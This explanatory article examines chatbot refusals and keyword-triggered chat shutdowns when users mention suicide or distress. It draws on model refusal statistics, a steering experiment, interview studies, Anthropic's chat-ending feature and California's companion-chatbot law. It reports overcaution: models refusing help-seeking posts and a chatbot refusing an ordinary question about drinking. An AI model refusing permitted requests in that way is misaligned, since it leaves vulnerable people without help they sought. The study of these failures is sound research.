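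Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused between 20.9% and 28.4% of posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models, including the recent Gemini-3.8-Flash, refused almost none. By comparison, a shutdown triggered by the word "suicide" would cut off everyone who used it.

Goel and colleagues traced some of these refusals to a pattern in the models' internal activity. They found the pattern by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, none of them about suicide, yet it predicted which suicidal posts a model would refuse. The models may therefore have been reacting to someone asking for help somewhat as they would to someone asking how to do harm, and a blocklist can't distinguish the two either.

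Suppressing this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusal rate from 34.0% to 0.3% on a set of posts weighted towards ones it had refused. But the share of its replies with at least one risky feature, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information, rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, as the model often gave bad answers to people it had previously refused.

Telling a model that a post was about suicide, without advice on how to respond, had a similar effect. On posts from a Reddit forum, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A company would be giving the model much the same information if its keyword filter passed on a warning instead of closing the chat.

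Instructions from clinicians worked far better. The models received a protocol for acknowledging what the person had said, checking their immediate safety and helping them find support. With both the protocol and the labels, 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a risky feature across all eight models, and nearly all of the improvement came from the protocol.

Another language model scored the replies, partly on behavior the protocol calls for, so the protocol might work less well in a real crisis. The tests also covered only the first reply. But the protocol changed only the context, so it is about as easy to add as a blocklist. It reduced both refusals and risky replies, which a shutdown can't do for the person whose chat it closes.

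### Why a closed chat costs more than a refused answer

Suppose a teacher needs 20 messages to book a class trip through the railway chatbot, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of messages at random. If the chatbot refuses only the flagged message, she rewords it and finishes after an average of 21 messages. If the chat closes and she has to start over each time, she needs an average of 36. With an error rate of 1%, the difference is small, with averages of about 20 and 22.

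A user whose chat is closed has to remember what she had already told the chatbot. She may lose the names, dates and discount cards she had entered, or several drafts of a letter. ChatGPT could end a chat this way when a user had only mentioned a blocked name in passing.

After a refusal, a user can still explain what they meant. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a man who had told a chatbot that one drink now made him tired, though he could have had a couple when he was young. It said it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He suggested that the chatbot should have checked whether it had understood him, as another person might. If a filter had closed the chat, he couldn't have corrected the chatbot.

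Asking questions matters most when someone may be in danger. A therapist told Tang and colleagues that clinicians ask whether a suicidal person has a plan, intends to carry it out, has the means and has tried before. The answers determine how urgently they act. A filter that closes the chat at the word "suicide" ends the conversation before anyone can ask these questions, and it responds the same way to a person with a plan, a worried sister and a student writing about *Hamlet*.

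Some people find the cutoff itself painful. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user said that when the chatbot stopped talking to him about a subject, he felt he was losing a friend. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

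The survey also gives some support to refusals. Participants rated examples from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the midpoint. Long-term effects averaged 4.07 and short-term effects 3.49. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, although he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center.

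Tang and colleagues took most of their examples from news stories and online complaints, which overrepresent bad experiences. People who volunteer for such a study may also have stronger feelings about chatbots than most users do. The results are therefore better evidence of how refusals can hurt users than of how often this happens.

### Should a chatbot ever hang up?

So far, most of the closed chats were closed by mistake. In 2025, MIT Technology Review published an argument that chatbots should be able to "hang up" on purpose when a user is in a delusional spiral, in which the chatbot agrees with the user's false belief and the user returns with a stronger version of it.

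Ending the chat could help because it clears the chatbot's earlier agreement from the context. Changing the subject leaves the earlier messages in place, and the user can return to the original topic.

But an abrupt ending can hurt people who have come to depend on the chatbot. One woman told Tang and colleagues that she manages a disability and saves her limited energy for the people she can see. She said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't fill her social calendar and would leave her sadder and more alone. Closing her chat because she spends a lot of time there might remove some of her support without replacing it.

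Both sides could be right about different people, depending largely on what they do after the chat closes. Calling a friend or going to bed may break the spiral. Pasting the old conversation into a new chat would restore most of the context, and another company's chatbot may be more agreeable. One user in the interviews switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a series of refusals.

Whether a cutoff helps users also depends on whether the system can recognize a delusional spiral. Keywords are poorly suited to this because people can describe delusions in everyday words. Someone might write that the station signs contain messages meant only for him. A rule that flags "signs" and "messages" would catch him, but it would also catch a passenger asking a railway chatbot why the signs on platform 4 show the wrong messages. A classifier that reads the whole conversation would have a better chance,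 but it would still have to tell a delusion from a novel, a religious belief or a joke.

The professionals interviewed had mixed feelings about referring people to crisis services. One said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought that sending people to human help was still the safest choice, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will react to what a chatbot writes. They generally supported referrals but wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the person's feelings first and offer a choice of services.

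Some responses fall between carrying on as before and closing the chat. One user suggested a "listening mode", in which people could keep writing while the chatbot stopped answering in its usual voice. A therapist suggested that the chatbot could later ask whether the person had called any of the services it had listed. Both require the conversation to stay open, so a keyword shutdown prevents them.

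#### Claude's last resort

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature that lets the models end persistently harmful or abusive conversations in the company's consumer apps. Anthropic introduced it mainly in case the models have welfare that such conversations could harm, though the company says it is highly uncertain whether they do.

In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations when the simulation allowed it. This happened mostly when users persisted after the model had refused several times and tried to change the subject.

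Unlike a keyword shutdown, which a single word can trigger, the feature lets the model decide whether to end a chat based on the conversation. Anthropic instructs the model to do so only after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to use the feature when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

Users can start a new chat at once, and their other chats stay open. They can also go back to an earlier message in the closed chat, edit it and continue from there. They therefore lose much less when a chat is ended by mistake. These options also mean the feature does little to stop a determined user, though keeping people out was not its main purpose.

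Anthropic's feature makes an exception for people at risk, unlike the proposal to hang up on users in delusional spirals, some of whom may be in danger. The model is supposed to continue the conversation if it detects the danger. How well this works depends on the model's disposition, including whether it detects the risk and follows the instruction. An outside rule that ends any conversation containing the word "suicide" would be more predictable, but it would cut off the conversations that Anthropic wants to keep open.

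### What the law requires when someone mentions suicide

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved that October, requires companion chatbots to refer users to human help but does not require them to end the conversation. Companies may offer a companion chatbot only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express any of these to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

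A chatbot could show the required notice with a hotline number alongside a reply to what the person had written, and stay available. The law also allows a company to show the number and close the chat, because it requires at least a referral but doesn't specify what should happen next.

Other parts of the law may encourage companies to choose the second option. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The report must describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and those "to prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions". A cautious lawyer could read that phrase as a reason to stop the model from discussing suicide at all, even supportively, and a blocklist would be the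 simplest way to show compliance.

Tang and colleagues also worry that such rules favor standard replies that are easy to defend in court. Some of their participants had found generic referrals dismissive or even unsafe. One woman avoided the American crisis line 988 because she feared it would trace her location and police might come to her door.

Still, there is a good case for requiring a referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research for TIME in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but frequently failed to direct people to help. A required notice addresses that failure with little downside for people who don't need it, as long as the conversation can continue.

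The rules may change as more states act. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape new state laws to exempt some of their main products.

California's annual reports will include the number of crisis referrals, which won't measure how many people got help. Because suicidal messages are rare, a crude filter could produce thousands of referrals for people who were never in danger. A company whose filter also closed those people's chats would report the same number of referrals as a competitor that let the chats continue.
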